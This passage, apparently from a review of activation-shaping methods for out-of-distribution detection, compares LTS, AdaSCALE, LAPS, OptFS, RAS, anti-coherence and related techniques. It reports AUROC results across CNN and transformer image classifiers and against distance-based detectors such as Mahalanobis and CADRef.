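LTS needs no training data and has one setting, the percentile. It almost matches SCALE on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 90.12%, and avoids SCALE's worst failures on transformers. But it ignores negative activations, a weakness it inherits from the ReLU correction. On EfficientNet-B1 and BEiTv2-B, it does worse than the plain energy score.

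AdaSCALE adjusts SCALE's percentile for each image. It alters the input slightly along a gradient and measures how far the activations move. According to Guglielmo and Masana, this relies on the observation that the same small disturbance shifts the strongest activations of OOD images much more than those of ID images. AdaSCALE compares an image's shift with those of reference ID images, chooses a percentile accordingly and computes the scaling ratio. The AdaSCALE-A version scales the activations, while AdaSCALE-L scales the logits. Both need a backward pass through the network for every image, which makes them slower than the other methods here.

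LAPS extends the two-sided clipping of BATS and TFEM. It estimates the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activations on in-distribution training images, then clips the unit's activations to a range around that mean. The range can be asymmetric, and its width depends on how the unit's statistics differ from the average unit's.

Catalyst and DAVIS use information that average pooling removes. Two channels with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a mean of 1, so their entries in the penultimate vector are identical. Catalyst uses statistics such as each channel's standard deviation and maximum to compute a scaling factor, while DAVIS incorporates them into the vector itself. According to Kim and colleagues, DAVIS also works on Swin and ConvNeXt, which pool a spatial map near the end. Neither method applies directly to a standard ViT, whose linear head reads the class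 token without pooling.

ActSub (activation subspaces) splits the penultimate vector into two parts according to how strongly each influences the logits. It finds these parts with a singular value decomposition of the final weight matrix, which identifies the directions in which a change alters the logits most and least. ActSub applies shaping to the more influential part and uses the other part as separate evidence of whether an input is out of distribution. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Guglielmo and Masana include ActSub in their comparisons.

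The main repairs ask for different things from the user:

| Method | Required besides the network | Settings to tune | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptFS | ID images | Number of intervals | A range of values is equally useful at every unit |
| RAS | Unlabeled ID images | None | The order of the activations identifies the class |
| Anti-coherence | Nothing | Percentile and $\lambda$ | OOD images produce more conflicting contributions |
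| LTS | Nothing | Percentile | Positive activations are less concentrated in ID images |
| AdaSCALE | ID images and gradients | Highest percentile; the others have defaults | OOD activations are less stable when the input changes |
| LAPS | ID images | Three settings for the clipping range | OOD activations leave their unit's usual range |

### Comparing the repairs

The next table gives average AUROC on the five OpenOOD v1.5 sets. The RAS results come from Guglielmo and Masana, and the rest come from Kim and colleagues. The two papers' energy baselines are close.

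| AUROC | Energy | MSP | LTS | AdaSCALE-A | LAPS | OptFS | RAS | Anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.71% | 81.21% | 90.12% | 88.85% | 86.34% | 87.64% | 86.55% | 90.65% |
| MobileNetV2 | 81.33% | 79.00% | 86.64% | 84.48% | 86.40% | 83.98% | not tested | 87.27% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.60% | 79.47% | 64.32% | 78.59% | 79.41% | 83.62% | not tested | 82.52% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.05% | 80.62% | 79.35% | 78.62% | 80.25% | 82.25% | 81.48% | 82.92% |
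| Swin-B | 64.20% | 79.33% | 76.71% | 79.06% | 83.22% | 83.12% | not tested | 83.29% |
| SwinV2-B | 72.82% | 81.75% | 79.66% | 81.15% | 85.13% | 84.13% | not tested | 85.06% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.63% | 80.33% | 80.37% | 83.65% | 84.76% | 85.50% | 84.86% | 86.32% |
| DeiT3-B | 77.71% | 83.01% | 82.04% | 82.78% | 83.81% | 83.31% | not tested | 83.44% |
| BEiTv2-B | 78.72% | 83.81% | 78.23% | 83.71% | 86.04% | 85.81% | not tested | 86.00% |

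The repairs show large gains over the energy score but much smaller gains, or none, over MSP. Anti-coherence beats the energy score by 10.9 points on ViT-B/16 and 28.7 on ConvNeXt-B, but it beats MSP by only 2.3 and 6.0 points on the same networks, and by 0.4 on DeiT3-B. LTS trails MSP on five of the six layer-normalized networks and matches it on the sixth, ConvNeXt-B.

Anti-coherence is the only repair in the table that also beats SCALE on ResNet-50, where SCALE reaches 90.24%. OptFS, LAPS and RAS perform somewhat worse than SCALE there but work on other architectures. On most transformers, the scores of anti-coherence, OptFS and LAPS are so close that a different selection of test images could change their order.

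AdaSCALE's ranking is less certain. Guglielmo and Masana report 91.62% for AdaSCALE-A on ResNet-50 and 82.43% on ViT-B/16, which are 2.8 and 3.8 points higher than Kim and colleagues' figures. By Guglielmo and Masana's figures, AdaSCALE-A would be the best method on ResNet-50 and nearly level with anti-coherence on the ViT. Kim and colleagues tuned only one of AdaSCALE's settings and left the others at recommended values, which may have lowered its scores in their tests.

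Anti-coherence and OptFS are also consistently weak on near-OOD images, which the averages obscure. On SSB-hard, MSP beats both methods on all seven networks with negative activations. On ViT-B/16, for example, AUROC is 69.03% for MSP, 66.18% for OptFS and 65.10% for anti-coherence. Their gains over MSP come mainly from easier images, such as those in Textures and OpenImage-O.

### Do the repairs fix the failures on ResNet-18?

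A method that works on transformers does not necessarily fix SCALE's failure on CIFAR-10, where the activations are already non-negative. Kim and colleagues report these averages:

| AUROC, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89.64% | 79.48% |
| SCALE | 86.21% | 80.64% |
| LTS | 78.82% | 81.26% |
| AdaSCALE-L | 83.08% | 81.64% |
| OptFS | 88.75% | 79.20% |
| LAPS | 89.99% | 79.40% |
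| Anti-coherence | 91.62% | 79.38% |

LTS and AdaSCALE-L do better than SCALE on CIFAR-100 but lose even more than SCALE does on CIFAR-10. Anti-coherence has the best result on CIFAR-10 but doesn't improve on the energy score on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few training images per class for the network to learn good features. This doesn't explain why SCALE, LTS and AdaSCALE-L all do better than anti-coherence on the same network.

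In Guglielmo and Masana's test, RAS improves on the energy score without tuning. The gain is very small on CIFAR-10, from 90.00% to 90.24%, and larger on CIFAR-100, from 80.15% to 82.09%.

### The remaining gap to distance-based detectors

Kim and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that anti-coherence trails the best detectors that compare an image with training data. On the six layer-normalized networks, the best of these detectors leads by 1.8 to 4.0 points of AUROC. They suggest that a method without class averages may be unable to close this gap. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance reaches 86.77%, compared with 82.92% for anti-coherence. CADRef, which also separates contributions by sign but measures how far they deviate from the training averages of the predicted class, reaches 86.24% on ViT-B/16 and 88.07% on ConvNeXt-B. On ResNet-50, CADRef reaches 89.43%, compared with 90.65%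 for anti-coherence, so a user willing to store training statistics could use CADRef on both kinds of network with little loss. CADRef doesn't work well on every network either, as its AUROC on EfficientNet-B1 is only 79.35%. Shaping can also be combined with distances. On a small SwinV2, Guglielmo and Masana found that applying RAS before computing the Mahalanobis distance lowered average FPR95 from 52.4% to 37.6%, slightly better than the 38.9% they obtained by giving every activation vector the same length.
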